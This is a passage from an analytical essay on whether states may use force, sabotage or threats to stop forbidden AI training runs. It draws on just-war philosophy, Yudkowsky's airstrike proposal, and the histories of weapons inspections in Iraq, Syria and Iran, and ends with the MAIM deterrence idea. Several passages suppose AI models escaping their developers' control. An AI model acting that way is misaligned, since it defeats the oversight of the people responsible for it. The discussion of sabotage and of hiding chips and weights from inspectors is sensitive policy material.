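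McMahan imagines an enemy who has written in his diary that he will kill you next week, when an illness will leave you paralysed. The police don't believe you, and you can't hide elsewhere because only one hospital can keep you alive. The enemy hasn't attacked anyone, but McMahan thinks you may kill him without doing him an injustice, because he is responsible for the danger you are in. McMahan even thinks that forming the intention would be enough to make the enemy liable to be killed. He objects to most preventive wars because governments can't read intentions reliably, and because the soldiers who would die often know nothing of their leaders' plans.

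The Oxford philosopher David Rodin thinks a wrongful act must already have begun before force can be justified as self-defence. In an interview with Gildea in *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, he imagines having an affair with the wife of a jealous and violent man, who is about to find a letter that reveals it. Even if Rodin knew that the man would then try to kill him, it would be wrong to shoot the man first. But if someone had pulled the lever on a machine that would kill its victim in a year, the attack would already have begun, and the victim could respond at once if he would have no later chance to stop it.

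Rodin also sees a paradox in treating hostile plans and preparations as grounds for attack. If Iran's plans and preparations make it liable to a preventive strike by the United States, then the United States makes itself liable to a strike by Iran when it adopts a policy of preventive strikes and prepares to carry them out. McMahan could reply that only unjust threats create liability, but each side will think its own threats are just. A coalition that publicly prepared to bomb data centres would face the same problem, and would need to point to a wrongful act that both sides could recognise.

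Starting a forbidden training run is a better candidate for justifying force than a hostile plan, because it is a definite act with a date. It also resembles pulling the lever that starts the machine in Rodin's example, since the danger might arrive without anyone making another decision. But Rodin's machine is certain to kill and whoever starts it intends that, whereas a training run has a disputed chance of killing people and its owners hope it won't. Whether the owners are liable therefore depends on whether imposing such a risk is a wrong that may be met with force.

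### A government that means no harm

Lango thinks a sufficiently extreme danger to a neighbouring state can be a just cause for force even if nobody wants the harm to happen. American criminal law distinguishes between harm caused on purpose, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Walzer's test mentions only the first, and Lango extends it to the other three. He argues that a germ that escapes from a weapons laboratory and causes a plague next door has violated the neighbour's territory just as an army would have.

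He also shows how small risks add up. If each country that keeps biological weapons has a 1% chance of causing a plague by accident, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% for ten countries and 26% for thirty. The risks from AI projects would add up in the same way, including projects run by the enforcing countries. Lango accepts the same point about weapons, and says the existing nuclear powers would have to disarm too.

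A person is reckless if he knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Leaders who went ahead after their own scientists had warned them of a 5% chance of mass death would be reckless. Leaders who had studied the evidence carefully and concluded that the risk was negligible might be neither reckless nor negligent, even if they were wrong. Experts disagree so much about superintelligence that many governments could make this defence, although it would be less convincing from one that had refused every outside check.

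If the leaders had taken proper care, they would be closer to what philosophers call innocent threats. The usual example is a man blown off a cliff by the wind, who will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that you may kill him, because he would otherwise violate your right to life. Michael Otsuka replied that you may not, because the man is no more responsible than a bystander. McMahan has elsewhere taken a position between them on cases of risk. He argues that a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of his own is liable to defensive force, because the driver chose to do something he knew could endanger others.

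By that reasoning, an engineer bears some responsibility if they understand the warnings, could easily work elsewhere and still choose to carry out the forbidden training run. But engineers in many countries trained very large models before any limit existed, and hardly anyone thinks this made it permissible to kill them. An agreement makes some difference, because other countries have relied on it and stopped such training. It still doesn't turn research into an attack, and many of the engineers will believe their work is safe.

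The soldiers guarding the site have a weaker connection to the danger, though an air raid might well kill them first. McMahan thinks that volunteers may share responsibility for an unjust attack their government is planning, because they agreed in advance to follow orders. Conscripts who know nothing of the plan have very little responsibility, so only a very grave threat could justify killing them. Cleaners at the data centre and families nearby have no responsibility for the attack.

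These differences affect how much harm is permissible. Rodin distinguishes narrow proportionality, which compares the threat with the harm to the person responsible for it, from wide proportionality, which covers harm to bystanders. Shooting someone to stop him slapping you is disproportionate in the narrow sense, even if there is no other way to stop him. An attack on a data centre would have to be proportionate in both senses.

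McMahan cites Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor as a strong example of justified prevention, partly because he believed it killed nobody. By the usual count it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, so Israel still has to justify those deaths. Warning a data centre before an attack can give everyone time to leave, but it also gives the owner time to copy the weights.

### Whether refusal is the wrong that force answers

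A state that joins the agreement and then expels inspectors has already done something wrong. An example from McMahan shows how that wrong might help justify force. A violent, drunken husband is holding his wife captive until he goes overseas in two days. Two days' captivity is not serious enough to justify killing him, but he has also given her good reason to fear for her life. McMahan thinks she is permitted to kill him in his sleep. The husband is liable because he is holding her captive, and killing him is proportionate because of the captivity and the danger of death together.

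The initial wrong has to be connected to the danger. If the husband had only lied on his tax return, that lie would not count. McMahan applies the same idea to Iraq. If Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, in breach of the 1991 ceasefire, that breach might have made it liable to preventive attack, because the weapons would have enabled it to attack unjustly later.

If a state that has agreed to inspections expels the inspectors to hide a dangerous training run, it removes a protection that other countries had against such a run. Its refusal could therefore be the wrong that makes a forcible response justifiable, provided the danger is real and grave enough.

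If the state is hiding nothing, its refusal creates fear but no danger. McMahan thinks that someone who bluffs can be liable to defensive force if his victim reasonably believes the threat. A government that shut out inspectors while hinting at a secret superintelligence might be liable in this way, but one that shut them out to protect ordinary military secrets would not be, since it had threatened nobody. Its people would have a serious complaint against anyone who bombed them by mistake.

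A state that is not party to an inspection agreement breaks no promise by refusing inspection. Even if it owes others some assurance, failing to give it is not a serious enough wrong to justify killing people, so the case for using force against such a state has to depend on the risk it is imposing.

### Yudkowsky's airstrike argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the best-known case for using force in a March 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large chip cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban. He also wanted diplomats to state that preventing extinction by AI came before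 preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that the theorist was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause. Although that war is also hypothetical, the world has seen what nuclear weapons do. Other critics thought his threats would backfire, because a government given an ultimatum might hide its data centres and speed up its research. Some asked what would give anyone the right to bomb a poor country that had signed no agreement and was training a model to find a cure for a local disease.

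Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons first, and that a conventional missile would be enough. The nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the other side. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he compared the strike to the force behind ordinary law, which should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". In his example, if North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, diplomats should first tell its government plainly to shut the site down or lose it. He thinks plain warnings prevent wars, and suggests that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he had misread Britain's polite ones.

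A clear warning is better than a surprise attack, but it does not show that the coalition has the right to make rules for a country that never agreed to them. A robber who says "your money or your life" also offers a way to avoid violence, and Yudkowsky himself accepts that predictable laws can be unjust. He conceded in 2023 that most treaties bind only their signatories and that attacking an outsider would be extraordinary.

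His argument against violence by individuals also limits what states could justify. He points out that attacking one AI company would be useless as well as wrong, because the others would buy its chips and carry on. An air strike on one country's data centre would fail for the same reason if most countries were still training large models. The strike he describes would protect a ban that was already working almost everywhere, so a government that bombed a rival while training its own models could not use his argument to justify it.

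Much of the remaining disagreement is about probability. Yudkowsky expects that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One online commenter on the *TIME* article put the risk at about 1% and thought that almost anyone who shared that estimate would call the proposals deranged. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million.

### A sum with invented numbers

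Suppose a model in training has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and an attack has a 30% chance of preventing this. The attack would save an expected 24 million lives:

0.01 × 0.30 × 8 billion = 24 million.

If the attack also had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed one billion people, the expected death toll from war would be 50 million. On these numbers, the attack would do more harm than good, but if there were no risk of war, it would do more good than harm.

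| Chance that the model kills everyone | Chance that the attack prevents it | Chance of a war that kills 1 billion | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 5% | 24 million | 50 million |
| 1% | 30% | none | 24 million | none |
| 1% | 3% | 1% | 2.4 million | 10 million |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 240 million | 50 million |

With a 1% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of success, the attack's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm only if the risk of war is below 2.4%. No government can estimate the risk of war accurately enough to distinguish 2% from 3%.

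The chance of success is also easy to overstate. Success means that the attack prevents human extinction, not only that the bombs hit the building. If the developer can rebuild in a year, or another country will soon train a similar model, most of the benefit disappears unless people use the delay to make AI safer. Likewise, the 1% should be the risk from this particular training run, which may be far smaller than the risk from AI over the next fifty years.

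Even if an attack's expected benefits outweighed its harms, that would not settle whether it was just, because the calculation gives the same weight to harming a reckless leader as to harming a child who lives beside the data centre. McMahan thinks that a state may intentionally kill people who are not liable to be killed only if, judged impartially, the consequences of not doing so would be disastrous. Extinction would plainly be a disaster, but it is less clear how likely it has to be before a government may kill innocent people to prevent it.

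### Very small probabilities

Suppose an attack would kill 100 people, carry no risk of war and have a 30% chance of success. By the same arithmetic, the attack would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above about one in 24 million. Hardly any developers of large AI projects could prove that their risk was lower than that, so this arithmetic would permit attacks on nearly all such projects.

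Counting future generations makes this worse. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, a one-in-6,000 chance would outweigh the 50 million expected deaths from war in the first example.

One old remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But any such threshold is arbitrary, and small risks accumulate. A hundred projects that each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction would together have about a 1% chance of causing it.

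Dipert sets a much higher minimum. He requires overwhelming evidence that an enemy is hostile and has, or soon will have, dangerous weapons, and he holds that a threat that is only "somewhat likely" never justifies an attack, however much harm the threat would do. The government must also have reason to trust its evidence, such as the good track record of that kind of source. On this view, a 1% risk could not justify bombing a data centre.

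Lango thinks a government must be reasonably certain that a war's benefits would outweigh its harms, because whoever wants to start a war has the burden of proof. Some just-war writers are less strict and consider a war proportionate unless its harms clearly outweigh its benefits. The first line of the table fails Lango's test, and so would many estimates that slightly favoured an attack.

The attack may also have a very small chance of causing extinction, for example by driving AI research into secret military laboratories with fewer safeguards. If a government counts a one in a million chance that the model will kill everyone, it should also count a one in a million chance that the attack will do the same. It usually has no good evidence for either number.

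The source of an estimate should therefore matter as well as its size. If tests had shown a model repeatedly trying to escape its developers' control and often succeeding, a 1% estimate of disaster would deserve serious attention. If someone gave a 1% estimate only because they couldn't rule disaster out, that would be a good reason to ask for an inspection, but not to kill anyone.

### If every state may do the same

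The Bush administration defended its attack on Iraq by pointing to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent wars of aggression and its threats against the United States. McMahan recalls the obvious reply that the United States also had such weapons, had fought such wars and was threatening Iraq, but nobody in Washington thought this gave Iraq a right to attack first.

American companies train many of the most powerful AI models. If a 1% risk of extinction justified an air strike, China or Brazil could justifiably bomb a data centre in Texas. The American government would be unlikely to accept a rule that allowed this.

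Estimates of the danger vary so much that some government would probably act on a mistaken one. If each of 20 governments had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that an attack was necessary, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 64%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. The governments' mistakes would not be fully independent, because many governments would read the same research, but whether an attack happened would still depend on the most worried government.

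Rodin finds it plausible that a general right of preventive war would make the world less stable, because old enemies such as India and Pakistan each have reason to fear the other. But he doesn't base his argument on this, since there is little good evidence about the long-term effects of such a right.

Dipert tried to test the question with a computer simulation. Two players repeatedly chose between peace and attack, and some players struck first when they expected an attack. Those who did often fared better than players who mostly copied their opponent's last move, and total destruction was sometimes lower. But total destruction rose when much more than 10% of the preventive attacks were mistaken. Dipert acknowledges that the 10% figure depended heavily on the costs and other probabilities he assumed.

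His simulated players were at least trying to prevent real attacks. A government worried about AI would be guessing about an accident as well as a rival's behaviour, so it would probably make more mistakes. If it bombed every state whose refusal had raised the chance of cheating from 20% to 36%, as in the earlier example, it would be wrong about cheating 64% of the time.

Dipert suggests that if a government can't persuade like-minded countries that have their own intelligence services, it should treat this as strong evidence that its case for force is too weak. For AI, those countries would also need their own technical experts. But Iraq shows that passing this test isn't enough. Dipert thought that the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland had probably satisfied it, and that it had been rational to feel "morally certain" that Iraq had chemical weapons. Searchers later found only old,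 degraded ones.

States could more reasonably accept a narrower rule that allowed force only against a training run far above a public limit, only if the attacker obeyed the same limit, and only after other governments had examined the evidence. The United States would then have to accept that a run of the same size in Texas could make it a target.

### Force short of war

An air strike on one building is very different from an invasion, and some philosophers want separate rules for it. Walzer called these rules *jus ad vim*, Latin for the justice of using force, in a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*. He had in mind measures such as the no-fly zones over Iraq in the 1990s, which involved some bombing but were much less destructive than a full war. He thought such measures should be easier to justify than war, though not too easy.

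Lango reaches a similar result within the traditional conditions. He suggests combining as little force as possible with as much diplomacy as possible, and would sometimes allow this even when diplomacy alone had a reasonable chance of working. In his example, North Korea has sold Syria a nuclear weapon, which is on a ship at sea. Syria might well agree to give it up, but other states could reduce the danger more by seizing the ship at once and negotiating to calm the crisis. The same reasoning would apply to seizing a cargo of AI chips, but the case is weaker because chips have many harmless uses and do no damage on arrival.

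In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba to stop more Soviet missiles from arriving. Dipert counts this as preventive force, since the missiles posed no imminent threat. He is unsure whether it was justified, because the Soviet Union could probably be deterred and the two sides had not yet exhausted diplomacy. Still, it gave the two governments time to find a settlement, which they reached six days after President Kennedy announced the blockade. An immediate air strike might instead have started the war both feared.

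Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, who developed Walzer's idea in 2013, added the condition that the force be unlikely to escalate into war. That condition would rule out the attack with a 5% chance of causing a war that kills a billion people, if "unlikely" takes account of how terrible the war would be. Sabotage that stopped a training run without killing anyone would be easier to defend. If it had a 10% chance of preventing the disaster and a 0.1% chance of causing the war, it would save an expected eight million lives and take an expected one million.

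Helen Frowe objected in 2016 that limited attacks do not need separate rules. She argued that the ordinary conditions already take into account how much harm an attack would do and whether something milder would work, so a small attack can meet them more easily. She seems right, and looser rules would also tempt governments to describe every attack as limited. The state under attack may not see it as limited, particularly if the first bombs also destroy the radar and air defences around its data centre.

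## Whether force has secured inspections in the past

Threats of force have brought weapons inspectors back into countries that had shut them out, most clearly in Iraq in 2002. Bombing has sometimes wrecked important equipment, but inspectors have usually seen less afterwards. In Iran, they still can't reach most nuclear sites about eighteen months after the first attacks. Nobody has used force over an AI inspection, so these older cases are the only precedents.

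### Iraq from 1991 to 1998

Iraq accepted inspections because it had lost a war. In April 1991, about five weeks after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Security Council passed Resolution 687, which kept sanctions on Iraq until it disarmed under inspection. The IAEA handled nuclear disarmament, and a new UN body called UNSCOM handled chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles.

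The inspectors soon found much that the bombers had missed. According to the US Air Force's later survey of the war, American planners started with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors eventually uncovered more than twenty. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that many bombs also missed their targets. By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

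Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of a team chasing lorries loaded with nuclear equipment. In September Iraqi officials trapped another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to return documents about the bomb programme.

In January 1993 Iraq stopped UN aircraft from flying inspectors in. The United States and its allies bombed Iraqi air defences, and on 17 January the US Navy fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, a nuclear plant near Baghdad. Fuhrmann describes this strike as punishment for Iraq's resistance to inspections. Two days later Iraq let the flights resume. This is probably the best example of bombing that restored access, but Iraq could meet the demand without giving up anything important.

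In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, Iraq's government made its largest disclosure of the 1990s. It handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and admitted that it had loaded bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

Threats of force made Iraq accept inspections twice in 1998, though neither success lasted. In February, with American forces gathering in the Gulf, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan persuaded Saddam Hussein to open eight presidential sites he had declared off limits. Iraq cut back its cooperation in August and ended it in October. On 14 November, American bombers were already in the air when Iraq backed down, and President Clinton recalled them. A month later, the head of UNSCOM reported that Iraq was obstructing his teams again.

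The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The strikes hit about 100 targets, but according to Fuhrmann, only one seems to have mattered to the nuclear programme. Iraq then refused to take the inspectors back, and for almost four years the only visits were brief annual IAEA checks on a known store of uranium.

Two other things made Saddam less willing to cooperate. In October 1998 Congress made his removal an aim of American policy, so he could doubt that compliance would save him. Early in 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on his security services, and had used the results to help choose targets for the December bombing. AI inspectors would have a similar problem, because a complete record of where a country keeps its chips could help an attacker choose targets.

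### The inspectors' return in 2002

On 12 September 2002 President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that action against Iraq would be unavoidable unless it met the Security Council's demands. Four days later Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. In November Resolution 1441 gave the inspectors stronger rights, including immediate access to Iraq's presidential sites, and they started work on the 27th.

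Over the next sixteen weeks UNMOVIC, the body that had replaced UNSCOM, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before. By 7 March the IAEA had made another 218 inspections at 141 sites. The teams found a few empty chemical warheads and a new Iraqi missile that could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq let them destroy about 70 of these missiles. The IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and showed that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

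Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, believed that Iraq would not have let his teams in without the American military build-up. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. But the United States had more than 200,000 troops in the region by then and did not want to keep them waiting. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

An American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, then searched Iraq for more than a year. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned biological weapons by about 1996. It also thought that Saddam hoped to restart some of this work once sanctions ended. Iraq could not prove what it had destroyed, because it had done much of the work in secret and kept poor records, and Saddam also preferred to leave Iran unsure whether Iraq still had such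 weapons.

The threat of invasion got inspectors into Iraq, and they were close to a correct conclusion about its weapons programs when the invasion forced them out. A government that masses an army to obtain inspections has to be willing to withdraw it if the inspectors find nothing, and the American government was not willing to do that in 2003.

### Coercive inspections and other bargains

In the summer of 2002, Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed "coercive inspections" of Iraq as a middle course. The Security Council would create a multinational military force strong enough to get inspectors into any site and stop traffic around it. If Iraq still resisted, it would face invasion. In return, the United States would promise not to attack while the inspections were working.

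That promise was as important as the troops, because a ruler who expects to be overthrown whether or not he cooperates gains little by cooperating. But Iraq would have had to accept a foreign army on its soil, a clash at one site could have started the war the plan was meant to avoid, and other countries might have had to supply soldiers for years. The Council never tried the plan. An early American draft of Resolution 1441 would have let armed escorts travel with the inspectors, but the final text only allowed inspectors to freeze movement around a site.

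In two other countries, inspectors gained access after both threats and offers. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that it had been "prepared to risk a war". The United States did not attack, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, until North Korea expelled them in December 2002.

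Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, and in December it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors in. Supporters of the invasion credit it with this result. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had also been trying for years to end his country's isolation, so fear was probably only one of his motives. In 2011 NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons.

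### Single strikes on reactors

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a raid in June 1981, and France, which had supplied it, never built a replacement. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used new Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had no organised nuclear weapons programme before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid, Saddam secretly ordered a weapons programme based on enriching uranium, or raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. By one often repeated estimate, the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Enrichment was slower and harder than the plutonium route, and Iraq managed the work badly, but Braut-Hegghammer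 concluded that Iraq was still on the threshold of being able to build a bomb ten years after the raid.

Defenders of Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor point out that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons before 1981, as recordings captured after 2003 confirm. Without the raid, he might have had the reactor and still started a secret enrichment programme. In 1991 Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, thanked the Israeli general who had commanded the raid for making the war against Iraq easier.

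Both sides could be partly right, since the raid closed one route to a bomb and seems to have made Saddam more determined to take another. But it did not help outsiders see what Iraq was doing. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites through the 1980s and did not discover the secret programme. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, warns that such attacks can push a programme into secrecy and give outsiders a false sense of security.

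Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 did more lasting damage to its target. Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea had helped build and that was not yet running. Syria had never declared the reactor, so it had no inspectors there to expel. Syria bulldozed the ruins, allowed the IAEA one visit in June 2008 and then refused further visits. The inspectors had found uranium particles, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

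Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to rebuild. The attack probably ended its effort to make plutonium, but inspectors did not get wider access until after Assad fell in December 2024.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The attacks on Iran are especially relevant to AI because inspectors were already working there. Iran had restricted their access for years, and on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. But inspectors still knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% usual in weapons, and inspectors had checked all but 8 kilograms of it. By the IAEA's standard, the whole stock would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

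Iran told the IAEA on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began attacking Iran that day and the United States later joined.

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned in late August, but only to Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power station. A September agreement in Cairo led to visits to other undamaged sites. In November the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged Iran's cooperation "at a number of facilities", as the Iranian news agency IMNA reported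 in *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. He was still asking to see the bombed sites when Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement later that month.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after Grossi attended American-Iranian talks in Geneva. Inspections stopped a second time. In early June the Agency was able to visit Bushehr, but none of Iran's other declared nuclear sites. Many of those sites, including a research reactor in Tehran, were not bombed in 2025, so damage alone does not explain why inspectors were kept out.

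Grossi announced that a memorandum between the United States and Iran later in June gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the Council is unlikely to act because China and Russia both voted against the referral. Iran's president said that his country would accept verification only as part of a wider agreement.

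Little had changed by late November. Bushehr was the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter, and the Agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained uranium. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* that Grossi had suggested a gradual return of inspectors, beginning with limited technical steps. On 1 December President Trump said that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

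Each side blames the other for the loss of access. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle prevents inspections, as Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed...* (2026). Iran's envoy replied that this reverses cause and effect and blames the victim, according to the state broadcaster's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). The inspectors left in June 2025 for safety, but that is a weak reason for keeping them out of undamaged sites a year later. Iran has a more practical reason to refuse, since Israel and the United States would learn from an inspection report what their bombs had missed.

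The 2025 attacks set back Iran's nuclear programme by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But nobody outside Iran can now locate its uranium stockpile, which inspectors had measured before the attacks. Inspectors have also not seen the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since February 2021. Whether the attacks left the attackers safer depends largely on whether Iran has another working enrichment plant, which is the kind of thing inspectors used to check.

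The second campaign also hurt the attackers. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers, and Vice President Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

### Studies of attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested statistically what made attacks on nuclear programs, or serious plans for them, more likely. They used all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000, including those in which a government seriously considered an attack and decided against it, such as India's plans in the 1980s to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta.

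Fear of what the other state would do with a bomb was the main factor in decisions to attack. Governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country they had fought before. Fuhrmann adds that every non-nuclear country attacked had an undemocratic government, although several democracies also built bombs or tried to. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers much. Other researchers have since rerun the analysis on Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and got the same figure for the effect of past conflict, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases.

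Fear of the consequences does appear to have prevented some attacks. India held back from bombing Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States held back from bombing North Korea partly because it feared a war. A government threatening to bomb a data centre therefore can't assume that others will believe it, particularly if it has never fought the country it is threatening.

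In a second study, from 2011, the same two scholars examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they worked. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because aircraft often missed or commanders did not know where the important sites were. The most successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, but the scholars note that such attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law.

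Sixteen attacks is a small sample. Several hit the same plants, and all involved only a few countries' programmes, so one unusual case can change the result. The studies also measured how much attacks delayed weapons programmes, not whether they made governments more willing to admit inspectors. The individual histories are better evidence on that question.

### How far a data centre resembles a nuclear site

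A large data centre is at least as easy to find as a reactor. A country with one such site would resemble Syria in 2007, when a single raid could destroy most of its nuclear programme. A country with dozens would be more like Iran, and small hidden clusters would resemble the Iraqi nuclear sites that American planners did not know about in 1991.

Chips are much easier to move than a reactor. In servers, 13,000 H100s weigh roughly 210 tonnes, so a dozen or so large lorries could carry them away after a public ultimatum. The owner would then need another building with enough power and cooling. Iran told the IAEA as the 2025 attacks began that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

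A country might also replace the chips it lost. Iraq didn't rebuild the Osirak reactor partly because it depended on a foreign supplier, and an embargo could likewise make chips hard to replace. But 13,000 chips are only a little over 1% of the roughly one million that researchers can't trace to an owner.

Model weights have no good equivalent in a nuclear programme because anyone who holds them can copy them as often as they like, which is impossible with stolen or hidden enriched uranium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

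Developers also save copies of a model during training to recover from breakdowns. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29 days on 100,000 H100s, and bombs destroy the site on day 23. If the owner has kept a recent copy elsewhere, the remaining six days of training would take about 60 days on a backup cluster of 10,000 chips. The attack would delay the run by less than two months, unless the attackers also found the second site. An attack before training began would set the owner back much further, but the attackers would have no forbidden run to cite as justification. The problem that the 2011 study found in nuclear cases would therefore be at least as bad for AI.

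The threat that returned inspectors to Iraq took 76 days to work, which is quick by diplomatic standards. In 76 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, 26 times the limit in the MIRI draft. If a threat is made after a training run has started, inspectors will therefore probably arrive after the model is finished, unless the state also agrees to switch the chips off at once.

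Inspectors of AI training who arrived late would find less evidence than inspectors did in Syria or Iraq. Uranium leaves particles that laboratories can identify years later. The best evidence of a training run is in the site's logs and stored files, which the owner can erase in minutes and a bomb might also destroy. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons, and a state that gave up a forbidden model might have the same problem, because inspectors could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

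A credible threat could still help get inspectors into a data centre in a weak country. The Iraqi cases suggest that a threat would work best if the demand were narrow and the country could trust that complying would prevent an attack. The attack on Iran will make that harder to believe, because the bombing began on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan. Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement have them.

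## When the refusing state is a nuclear-armed rival

The United States and China are the two countries most able to train a dangerous AI system and the hardest to coerce. Either can veto Security Council sanctions, block an inspection of itself under the MIRI draft, and answer an air strike with nuclear weapons. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of extinction, an attack did more harm than good if it carried a 5% risk of a war that killed a billion people. An attack on a nuclear power could easily carry a higher risk of such a war.

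Some writers expect the two rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Others think that if both governments understood the danger, they would want to stop, and each would mainly need to know that the other had stopped too.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out the sabotage idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the argument into four steps before criticising it:

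1. The first country with superintelligence could improve its weapons and cyberattacks until even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist it.
2. China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it in this way, so it would threaten to sabotage an American project.
3. The United States would rather slow down than fight China.
4. Both countries therefore hold back, and the balance of power survives.

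The same reasoning would apply if China were ahead. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to physically destroying a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that leading projects are easy targets because their data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. They add that a superintelligence that escaped its makers would threaten everyone, so even allies of the country building it would have reason to worry.

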